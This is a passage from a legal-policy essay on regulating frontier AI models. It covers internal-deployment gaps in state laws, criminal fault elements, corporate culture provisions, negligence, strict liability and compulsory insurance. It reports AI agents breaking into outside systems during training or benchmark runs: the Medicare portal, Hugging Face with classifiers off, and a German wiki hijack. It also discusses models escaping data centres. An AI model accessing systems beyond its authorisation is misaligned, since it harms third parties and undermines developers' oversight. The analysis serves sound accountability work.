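| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Regularly, to the state emergency agency |
| Normal deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
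| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Unlike California, New York forbids a large frontier developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts. It does not describe any model or its risks, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, in addition to any other penalties.

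The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It probably covers the San Francisco company's model if engineers in the New York office use it. If the company blocked that office from using the model, the act would probably no longer apply, but the risk to New Yorkers would be about the same.

The new office can also make rules to implement the act and can consider requiring more reports. It might be able to define "extensively", or ask for more than a summary, without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable general power. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the Attorney General had announced a team to enforce the law.

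### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Agencies would have to persuade a court that federal law already overrides it, or Congress would have to pass a statute that does. At least one proposal circulating in late 2026 would do so in part. Illinois still legislated seven months after the order.

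SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The contract exception could matter particularly for unreleased models, since a company might build one for a defence or intelligence agency and never sell it to anyone else.

### South Korea and China

South Korean and Chinese law mostly do not regulate unreleased models. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses to identify and reduce risks throughout the life of AI systems trained with very large amounts of compute, and a decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. But the Act covers businesses that develop and provide AI, or use it to provide products and services, so it probably does not cover a developer that keeps its model to itself. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, explicitly exclude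 organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. China's research ethics rules might cover some frontier research, because they require expert review of certain projects, including work on highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health. But a general-purpose model built for no particular situation fits that description poorly.

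### Three gaps in the rules on internal deployment

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and a US Senate bill, and found three gaps in all of them. The first is uncertainty about scope, as with Recital 97 and the word "extensively". The scope of the Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is uncertain in a different way. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems for dangers including scheming and loss of control.

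The bill's definition of a developer arguably includes a company that builds a system only for its own research. Such a company would have to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, and the sanction that Kwon and Casper discuss is a ban on deployment by companies that don't cooperate. They conclude that the bill has no way to enforce its duties for a system that stays in the developer's custody. The ban would still worry the San Francisco company if it hoped to release the model later, but not a company that planned to profit from using its model without ever releasing it.

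The second gap is that the rules require checks on models at particular moments, but internal models change constantly. Many small changes can add up to abilities that nobody has assessed, even if no single change seemed big enough to report. A quarterly summary will eventually be due, but the model it describes will still be changing.

The EU's Code handles this better than the state laws do. Signatories must update their Model Report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it has gained new tools or more computing power for each answer. However, the developer decides which changes are material, and Kwon and Casper worry that it could judge each small change separately and never assess their combined effect.

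The third gap is that regulators lack information. Kwon and Casper show that this problem is circular because a regulator can demand documents from a company the law covers, but often only the company knows the facts that would show it is covered, such as how much compute it used. New York's register lists developers but not their models. The quarterly summaries describe risks, but nobody checks them against the company's own test results. Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper published their paper in January 2026, and its yearly audits could provide some of that checking if auditors can see internal models as well as those on sale.

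Kwon and Casper suggest that the law could cover an internal model once a company relies on it for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with fewer safeguards. These criteria are closely tied to how dangerous a model is, but a regulator would have to take the company's word for most of them. The alternative is to measure the total computing power a company uses to run the model internally. That is easier to verify and harder to manipulate, but it would rank a harmless model that sorts millions of invoices above a dangerous one that runs for an afternoon. A regulator could use this measure to find out which models exist, then ask about access and safeguards before deciding what to require.

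## Criminal law when no person intended the act

A person who deliberately breaks into a government computer in Australia can go to prison. In June 2026 an OpenAI model still under development got into one, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties for the breach, according to Bot Mutiny. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the company had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. That is a likely explanation, since Australia's main hacking offence requires that someone meant to do it.

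Most serious crimes have two parts, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind. Someone who takes a stranger's umbrella by mistake hasn't committed theft, because they lacked the guilty state of mind. Australia's federal Criminal Code uses four states of mind, which it calls fault elements. Intention and knowledge are the most demanding. Recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and unjustifiably taking it. Negligence requires no awareness of the risk, but the person must have fallen so far short of reasonable care, and the risk must have been so high, that the conduct deserves criminal punishment.

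An AI agent can commit the act a crime requires without any person having the required state of mind. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor has to find that intent or knowledge in a person or a company. Critics quoted by GovTech worry that blaming the AI gives companies a loophole, and one of them, Rumman Chowdhury, points out that an agent stays dormant until a human gives it an objective. Setting the objective does cause the agent to act, but the person who sets it does not necessarily intend every means the agent finds of reaching it.

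### Australia's computer offences

Part 10.7 of the Code dates from 2001, and its offences still appeared in the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026). The most relevant, section 478.1, carries a maximum of two years in prison. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* lists its three elements: a person causes unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data; intends to do so; and knows that it is unauthorised.

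The first element is easier to prove against a developer than it may seem. Under the *Cybercrime Act 2001* (Attorney-General's Department, 2004), a person causes access if their conduct "substantially contributes" to it. Engineers who give a model a task, tools and a live internet connection arguably do that. Modification includes adding data, so it would cover the small test file that OpenAI says its model created on the Medicare server. The data must also be "restricted", meaning that an access control system limits who can reach it. The model needed no password, so the defence would argue that the portal had no such system for the files the model read.

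The case fails on the other two elements. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the model to enter the portal, or to have known at the time that it was doing so. Learning about it in August doesn't count, because the required state of mind must exist at the time of the act. The law firm Sparke Helmore likewise expects intention to be difficult to prove when a model acts on its own.

Section 477.2, which carries up to ten years in prison for modifying data, is a little less demanding, because the person need only be reckless about whether the change will impair the data. But they must still know that the modification is unauthorised.

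Sections 478.3 and 478.4 also make it an offence to possess or produce data intending that someone use it to commit a serious computer offence. "Data" includes programs, so it probably includes a model's weights. A criminal group that trained or stole a model to break into banks could therefore be guilty before using it. A developer without that intention could hold the same weights, with equally poor security, and commit neither offence. Because these offences depend on purpose, they do little about risks that don't depend on how a model is used.

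Queensland has a broader offence, set out in the Crime and Corruption Commission's *Operation Impala Exhibit 11 Section 408E Criminal Code Computer hacking and misuse*. It is a crime to use a restricted computer without its controller's consent, and the basic offence mentions neither intention nor knowledge. The prosecution would still have to persuade a court that a company "uses" a computer when its model accesses the computer without anyone intending it. Queensland law also generally excuses events that the defendant did not foresee and an ordinary person would not have foreseen, although that excuse weakens as more such incidents are reported.

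### American and British hacking law

The basic offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 have much the same structure.

| Offence | Act | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, section 478.1 | Causing unauthorised access to restricted data, or modifying it | Intending this and knowing it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| US, section 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Intending the access | Usually 1 year for a first offence, 5 if aggravated |
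| UK, section 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function | Intending to get access and knowing it is unauthorised | 2 years |

The American act has lower fault requirements for damage. The unauthorised access must be intentional, but a person can then be guilty of damaging the computer through recklessness, or in some cases with no fault about the damage at all. American courts have disagreed about what authorisation means for websites open to the public. In a dispute between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, a federal appeal court thought in 2022 that copying pages anyone can view without logging in was probably not access without authorisation. OpenAI could use that reasoning for public pages on the Medicare portal, but it would help less with internal program files.

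The July breach of Hugging Face comes closer to these offences than the Medicare incident does, because OpenAI had told its models to hack something. ImmuniWeb, a security company, reports that OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with the models' usual safety classifiers turned off. Under the British act, the intention to get access need not be directed at any particular computer, but OpenAI's staff intended access to their own test machines, which they were entitled to.

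Britain also has an offence aimed at catastrophes, section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2015. It covers unauthorised acts that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. Recklessness about the damage is enough, and the maximum sentence in the worst cases is life imprisonment. However, the defendant must know that the act is unauthorised, so an AI agent's unplanned intrusion would probably fall outside this section too.

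### How a company can be at fault

A company has no mind, so courts need a way to decide what it intended. American federal law generally makes a company guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule doesn't cover cases where no employee has committed a crime. Some courts have combined what different employees knew, but combined knowledge does not amount to an intention to break in.

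Part 2.5 of Australia's Criminal Code goes further. A company does the physical act if an employee, agent or officer does it within the scope of their authority. An AI agent is almost certainly not an "agent" in this sense, because it is not a legal person, but the engineers who started the run are employees. The company has the required intention, knowledge or recklessness if it authorised or permitted the offence, even tacitly. A prosecutor can show this through the board or a senior manager, or through corporate culture. Culture is enough if the company's attitudes, policies or practices encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or if the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey it.

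Suppose a developer's scoring software gives a model full marks for any correct answer, including one taken from behind a login page. Engineers complain, but their managers tell them not to change it because the scores are improving. That looks like a culture that tolerates unauthorised access. Dana McKay of RMIT University made a related point about the Medicare incident, telling Information Age that calling it "misaligned" was a bit disingenuous because the models are programmed to overcome obstacles. But a company can reward persistence without tolerating crime, and prosecutors have seldom used the culture provisions even against ordinary companies.

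For negligence, a court can look at the company's conduct as a whole, even if no single employee was negligent. Inadequate supervision and a poor system for passing information to the people who need it both count as evidence. Negligence fits the Medicare incident much better than intention does, but it is not enough for any of the federal hacking offences discussed above.

### Whether warnings make a developer reckless

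Recklessness depends on what the defendant knew beforehand. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that employees had known for weeks but the company had not disclosed it. If the people responsible for training runs knew about the hijacking before 19 June, they would find it difficult to say that they had never imagined anything like the Medicare intrusion. If they learned of it later, it would not show that they knew of the risk in June.

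Developers have much less room for this defence now. Sparke Helmore describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Anthropic's model compromised other organisations' systems from a partner's test environment after a misunderstanding about whether that environment had internet access. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of similar misbehaviour in tens of thousands of incidents across the leading developers. PM&C wrote that such incidents "were warnings months ago and are a reality now".

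A developer could answer that the risk in any one training run is tiny, but the risk adds up over many runs. If one run in 10 million leads to a break-in, a company that carries out 2 billion runs should expect about 200 break-ins, and the chance of none is practically zero. Under the Code, a person intends a result if they are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events, so a prosecutor might argue that the company intended the break-ins. I doubt that courts would accept that argument.

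A construction company that builds a hundred towers may know that someone will probably die, but nobody says it intended the death. Prosecutors could more realistically allege recklessness, where the offence allows it, because they could treat an AI developer's whole training programme as the conduct and ask whether running it without better controls was justifiable.

### Offences of creating a danger

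Some general criminal offences cover endangering other people, whatever the product or activity. In Victoria, recklessly doing something that places or may place another person in danger of death carries a maximum of ten years in prison. The offence does not require that anyone be hurt or that a model be on sale. A Melbourne developer that knew its model attacked hospital networks and connected it to the internet anyway could plausibly be guilty.

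The Victorian offence is much weaker against unlikely disasters because the defendant must have foreseen the danger as probable, and courts ask whether the risk of death was appreciable. A one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people might well fail that test, although under workplace safety law a court would weigh the size of the harm as well as its likelihood. New South Wales has no equally general offence, while England has a statutory offence of public nuisance that covers recklessly creating a risk of serious harm to the public.

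Gross negligence manslaughter requires no intention and no awareness of the risk, but somebody must have died. The prosecution has to prove a duty of care, a breach bad enough to deserve criminal punishment, and that the breach caused the death. Causation is hard to prove if thieves stole the model, because a free and deliberate act by another person usually breaks the chain of causation. An AI agent's act probably wouldn't break it, since the law does not treat the agent as a person making a choice.

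Workplace safety offences can apply without proof of intent or negligence, and the Australian Government's *AI and Australian law* includes workplace safety among the general laws relevant to AI. The defence lawyer Avinash Singh, quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), says that no criminal offence now covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. That is roughly true of hacking, but too broad as a general statement.

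### What the rapid review recommended

Recommendation 8 of PM&C's review asks the Attorney-General's Department, together with the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies, to consider reforms. According to Bot Mutiny, the recommendation gives two options, which the government could combine. One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The other is a failure-to-prevent offence, which would apply to a company responsible for developing a model that engages in harmful conduct, if the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the Home Affairs Minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

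The failure-to-prevent offence would apply to whoever developed the model, even if they never released it. But the offence requires the model to do something harmful first, so a company that left its weights unprotected would not commit it merely because thieves copied them.

Penalties for non-compliance could apply before anything went wrong. The government is considering one duty that would require security controls at every stage of development and another that would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. A prosecutor could act against a developer that deliberately ignored either. Australia already punishes some technology companies for omissions. Since 2019, according to AustLII, it has been an offence for hosting services to fail to tell the federal police within a reasonable time about certain violent material.

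None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) reported on 20 November that the Australian government planned more consultation before drafting legislation.

### The bribery model

Section 7 of Britain's Bribery Act 2010 is the best-known failure-to-prevent offence. A company is guilty if someone who performs services for it pays a bribe to win business for it, even if no manager knew. The company has a defence if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Britain later created similar offences for tax evasion and fraud, with a defence of "reasonable procedures", and Australia adopted one for foreign bribery in 2024.

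Copying this for AI is difficult because section 7 begins with a crime committed by a person, and a model can't commit a crime. Parliament would have to define harmful conduct without referring to a state of mind. It could list outcomes, such as access to a computer without its owner's permission. It could also cover acts that would be crimes if a person did them intentionally, as California's SB 53 does in part of its definition of catastrophic risk.

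Parliament would also have to decide which side must prove whether the company took adequate precautions. Under section 7, the company must prove that its procedures were adequate. As worded, Recommendation 8 makes the failure to take reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution would normally have to prove it. That is fairer to defendants but makes the offence harder to prosecute, because most of the evidence would be in the developer's own records.

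British government guidance on section 7 recommends procedures in proportion to the risk, commitment from senior managers, risk assessment, checks on business partners, staff training and regular review. For an AI developer, reasonable procedures might include:

- testing whether a training environment can reach the internet, instead of relying on what staff believe about it;
- letting research models read stored copies of websites, or only approved live ones;
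- monitoring runs as they happen, with somebody on duty who can stop them;
- keeping logs and giving staff a quick way to report an intrusion to the organisation affected.

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such hacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That is true of many hacking tests, but a model learning to do online research needs something like the web, so stored copies of web pages would be a more realistic precaution. According to OpenAI, its model had live internet access without the full safeguards of a public product, and the company took 54 days to find the Medicare intrusion. A jury could reasonably find that OpenAI failed to take reasonable steps, though the company would reply that other developers were doing the same.

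### Objections

A new crime could discourage useful research. Developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and a company that fears prosecution may test less or keep fewer records. A company that reports its own offence may still be convicted. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small British refurbishment firm, under section 7 even though its new management had discovered the bribes and reported them to the authorities. The disclosure protections suggested in Recommendation 4 would have to cover companies that report themselves in this way.

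Olivia Shen, a national security and AI expert, suggested in The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) that the government might use the fines of up to $109.2 million planned for social media companies as a benchmark. She said anything lower would look too lenient, and anything much higher could put off AI investors, who can leave a small market like Australia fairly easily. Walsh thinks it is almost impossible to fine these companies enough and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable. Personal liability would be harder to treat as a business cost, but it would require proof of what a particular executive did or failed to do.

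Singh doubts that criminal law is a suitable way to hold companies accountable for behaviour that may be unpredictable. Punishing a careful developer because its model did something no one could have foreseen would be unjust. Requiring reasonable steps largely solves this problem, because companies would be punished for failing to take precautions, and a company can foresee that agents will sometimes break into websites even if it can't predict which one will be next. Proof would still be difficult, as Michael Duffy of Monash University warned in Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*. Ed Santow of the University of Technology Sydney told the same outlet that civil penalties would be more useful, with criminal charges for reckless disregard of safety. He compared this to workplace safety law, although Australia's model workplace safety law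 makes breaches of its main duties crimes even without recklessness.

Criminal law is least useful after a catastrophe, because a trial can't undo one. The threat of punishment may not help much beforehand either, because an executive willing to risk a disaster that could kill their own family is unlikely to be deterred by the prospect of prison. To help prevent a catastrophe, prosecutors would have to bring cases over near misses and skipped precautions, which they can do only if they hear about them.

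## Civil liability for catastrophic harm

Anyone a company has injured can sue it without needing a prosecutor or any other official to approve the case. They sue mainly under tort law, which covers harm between people who may have no contract with each other. Tort law applies to new technology automatically unless a statute overrides it. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that no American statute shields software in general.

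The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful before anything goes wrong. Suppose a training run has a 2% chance of doing $50 million of damage to strangers. A developer that is sure it would have to pay faces an expected loss of $1 million, so it should be willing to spend up to that much to remove the risk, even if no regulator knows the run exists. Gabriel Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that this is the great advantage of liability. But the incentive works only if the victims would win in court and the developer could pay.

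### Negligence

Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The person suing must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

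The duty of care is broad where people's bodies or property are at risk. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung explain that a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, and that a developer can breach it by carelessly developing, storing or releasing a model. A person with no connection to the developer could therefore sue over a model that was never for sale.

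Courts are more reluctant to make a company pay for a crime committed by someone else, such as a thief who stole a model's weights, but they sometimes do. In 1970 the House of Lords held that the British government could be liable to the owner of a yacht damaged by young offenders who had escaped while the officers guarding them were in bed. A developer that protected its weights badly would be in a similar position, although the thief might cause harm much later and much further away.

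To decide whether somebody was careless, courts weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, leaving out a precaution is negligent if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. If cutting off internet access during a hacking test costs $200,000 and removes a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, the precaution is worth $1 million and the developer should take it. Judges seldom have such figures, but the principle takes unlikely catastrophes into account, unlike some criminal offences.

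*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary safety standards already matter in American negligence cases, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and the promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023. A developer that skipped tests it had publicly promised would find it hard to argue that its conduct was reasonable. The safety frameworks that California requires could be used against developers in the same way, which gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

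Following the rest of the industry is not a complete defence either. In a 1932 case that *Catastrophic Liability* also discusses, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few other tugs carried one. Hand, again writing for the court, still held the owner responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

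HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it did not foresee its models' attack on Hugging Face and did not know of it until Hugging Face disclosed it. That would not settle a negligence case, because the test is what a reasonable developer would have foreseen. The same defense would be even weaker after a second such attack.

### Proving the cause

The claimant must also prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a week of safety tests and its model later shuts down a hospital's network. An injured patient would have to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would have acted on the results. Weil argues that this will be difficult because nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

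Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax rules of proof that would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a manufacturer leaves a warning off a product, American courts often presume that the injured person would have heeded it. Ramakrishnan would go further and let a jury infer negligence from the malfunction alone when a model does something plainly unacceptable. California already bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. None of this helps a victim who cannot tell which company's model was responsible, and the developer usually holds the logs of an unreleased model.

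### Losing money without being injured

People who lose only money find it much harder to recover damages in negligence than people who are injured or whose property is damaged. Judges allow claims for this "pure economic loss" only in narrow circumstances because they fear that one accident could otherwise lead to endless claims. An AI agent that disabled a country's payment system for a week might cost businesses hundreds of billions of dollars without damaging any property, and most of them probably could not recover the money. Much of the victim's loss from the Hugging Face breach, such as staff time, may also be pure economic loss.

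Australian courts make an exception for some vulnerable and identifiable victims. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, and nearby growers lost their export market though their own crops were healthy. The High Court let them recover damages. An organisation whose computers an AI agent had entered might be able to use that reasoning, but the millions of people affected by a financial collapse probably could not.

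Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to economic loss when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. He frames the duty around the release of AI agents, so courts would have to extend it further to cover an agent that escaped during training.

### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. American courts impose it for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the latest version of the American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

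Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that testing and using advanced models should qualify as ultrahazardous activities. OpenAI tested a model with few safeguards, the model broke into at least four services, and the company took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Porcaro accepts that a court might refuse to apply strict liability, because the rule has traditionally dealt with injuries and property damage rather than stolen data.

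Ramakrishnan sees two other obstacles. Courts have usually declined to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things, including guns, reasoning that the danger comes from how buyers use them. Judges may also come to see the activity as common as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. The first obstacle mostly disappears before release, because a developer running its own model is the user, not the seller.

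Ramakrishnan's main policy objection to strict liability is that a company must pay for all the harm it does, while much of the good it does goes to other people. A developer might then withhold a useful medical model because it would have to pay for every honest mistake. Weil would address this by subsidising the beneficial kinds of AI, but Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change which questions a developer lets its model answer. The objection is strong for released models but weaker for internal ones, because their first benefits go mainly to the company.

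### Rylands v Fletcher

Under an older rule in English law, someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. The rule comes from a case in the 1860s, in which a mill owner named Rylands had a reservoir built on his land. The water burst through old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, and the courts made Rylands pay even though he had not been careless himself.

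The rule in Rylands v Fletcher, on dangerous things escaping from land, may not cover a model that copies itself out of a data centre, although this resembles such an escape. English courts have limited the rule to extraordinary uses of land, and claimants can no longer use it to recover for personal injury. It is also unclear whether software that leaves through a network cable is the sort of "thing" the rule covers.

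Australia's High Court absorbed the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), so an Australian claimant now has to prove carelessness. In that case, a contractor's welding set fire to a cold store in Tasmania and destroyed a company's frozen vegetables. The court kept some of the old rule's strictness. The care required rises with the danger, and a person in control of premises who allows a dangerous activity there remains responsible if a contractor does it carelessly. If a court applied this to AI, a developer could not escape liability by blaming an outside firm for leaving the developer's test environment connected to the internet.

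### Product liability

Australian consumer law makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by unsafe goods without proof of fault, but only if the manufacturer supplied the goods in trade or commerce. American states disagree on whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan points out that even if they all decided it was, product liability would still exclude internal deployment, the theft of weights and many open-source releases.

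A new EU directive settles that software counts as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. As under the AI Act, that might include a system a developer uses in its own European offices, but not a model still in training.

### When the harm exceeds what a company can pay

Even a claimant with a perfect case can collect only what the defendant has. Suppose an AI project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, which is an expected loss of $100 billion. A developer worth $50 billion can expect to pay at most 1% of its worth, or $500 million. This is 0.5% of the expected loss, so the developer has far too little financial reason to avoid the harm. A developer worth $1 trillion would expect to pay at most $10 billion, or 10% of the expected loss.

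Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among several sets of safety measures. The table shows the totals under strict liability, in millions of dollars.

| Safety measures | Their cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected payout | Total for the developer | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
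| None | 0 | 2% | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive measures are much the best for everyone together, but a developer that cares only about money will choose the basic ones.

Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue for negligence, under which a careful developer has a chance of owing nothing. Negligence does improve the developer's incentive to take precautions, but not nearly enough. If a court would excuse any developer that took the advanced measures, the developer would switch to them, because they would cost $50 million in all, compared with $60 million for the basic measures including the expected payout. But if the court would excuse only developers that took the comprehensive measures, the developer would have to spend another $190 million to avoid an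 expected payout of $50 million. It would stay with the basic measures and risk bankruptcy.

Companies also care about things other than money, and their executives presumably don't want to die in a catastrophe. But liability adds little to those motives once the possible harm far exceeds the company's assets.

### Smaller harms that give warning

Liability works much better for harms that a company can afford to pay for, especially if they happen often. Other developers can then learn from one judgment what care the courts expect, and claimants can demand internal documents that outsiders would otherwise not see. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that the reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the financial cost does.

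The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide show how litigation can bring a developer's safety practices into open court. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, has alleged that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week so that it could release a model before Google did. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, so the company's testing schedule is now in dispute. A suit over an agent that broke out of a test could similarly lead a court to examine how a developer supervises its training runs.

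Many cases settle before a court rules on them. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) complain in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

The threat of a lawsuit, like that of prosecution, can also make a developer less willing to look for danger. A test that reveals a serious risk is evidence that the company knew about it, and that knowledge can lead a jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI because society depends on developers to discover the risks. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and "in certain respects perverse".

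### Weil's proposal

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the fact that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which nobody could pay compensation. Weil would treat frontier development as abnormally dangerous, like using dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, the examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*. If a model caused a lesser harm, the developer would pay for that harm and also pay punitive damages for having risked a catastrophe.

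Suppose a method of training agents has a one in a million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million, almost none of which the developer would pay. The method also has a one in 1,000 chance of producing an agent that does $5 million of damage to a hospital's computers. To charge the developer $10 million on average for the catastrophic risk, a court would have to add $10 billion to the hospital's award, because the developer has only a one in 1,000 chance of having to pay it. A developer that expected such a verdict would have a strong reason to fix the training method now.

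The award in this example is 2,000 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), by Cristian Trout, raises the same constitutional doubt and adds that the change would affect all of tort law. Such an award would also be difficult in Australia, where New South Wales, for example, does not allow punitive damages in negligence claims for personal injury.

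The damages also depend on a probability that nobody knows. If the jury thought the chance of catastrophe was one in 100,000, the award would be $100 billion. Trout doubts that such an uncertain signal would make developers much more careful. Trout also points out that there may be no smaller harm to attach the damages to. The theft of a model's weights could well be such a case, because nothing visible would happen until somebody used them.

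Weil argues that existing negligence law would not hold a developer liable if it took every known precaution and the model still did something that current science could not have predicted or prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead at all can be negligent, and cites Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 House of Lords case that people should not play cricket on a ground where they cannot do so without substantial risk. A Pennsylvania court similarly held in 2014 that a company can be liable for selling a drug too harmful for anybody to take. Ramakrishnan's argument is more convincing than Weil's for the release of a model, but judges may be more reluctant to find that a company should never have begun a piece of research. Courts sometimes dismiss claims that would condemn a whole activity.

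### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could make a developer pay some of the cost of a catastrophe before any harm occurs, since premiums are due whether or not anything goes wrong. If a developer had to buy $20 billion of cover and the insurer put the chance of a full payout at 1%, the premium would be at least $200 million. Measures that halved the risk would save the developer about $100 million, and the insurer would also have a reason to check that they worked.

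But an insured company has less to lose, which can make it careless. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when an insurer's supervision outweighs this effect, and finds that it is most likely to do so for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders rather than customers. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, and so has an interest in the answer. Trout does not claim that the ordinary market will provide catastrophe cover, and recommends a law requiring a few major developers to insure specifically against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they would own together. Each would then have a financial stake in the others' safety. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer.

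Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of a large American nuclear reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every other operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to around $16 billion. The operators' liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about the rest. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes that AI developers should likewise have strict but capped liability for the most serious accidents, and that victims should be able to claim only from the developer.

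A liability cap makes the risk easier to insure. Trout argues that it weakens deterrence only slightly because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, but this is true only if the cap is close to the company's total worth. With a cap of $16 billion, the $50 billion developer in the earlier example would expect to pay at most $160 million instead of $500 million. The nuclear industry can also spread a loss across more than 90 American power reactors, while there are only a handful of frontier developers. Five developers worth $50 billion each could cover only 2.5% of a $10 trillion catastrophe, even if they gave up everything they owned.

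For losses on that scale, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government act as insurer and charge each developer a fee based on its risk. The fees would pay for research into reducing the danger. This avoids the asset limit, because the developer pays while it still has money. The government would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, as Weil's juries would, but it could employ experts and correct its estimate every year.

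### Asking a court to stop the work

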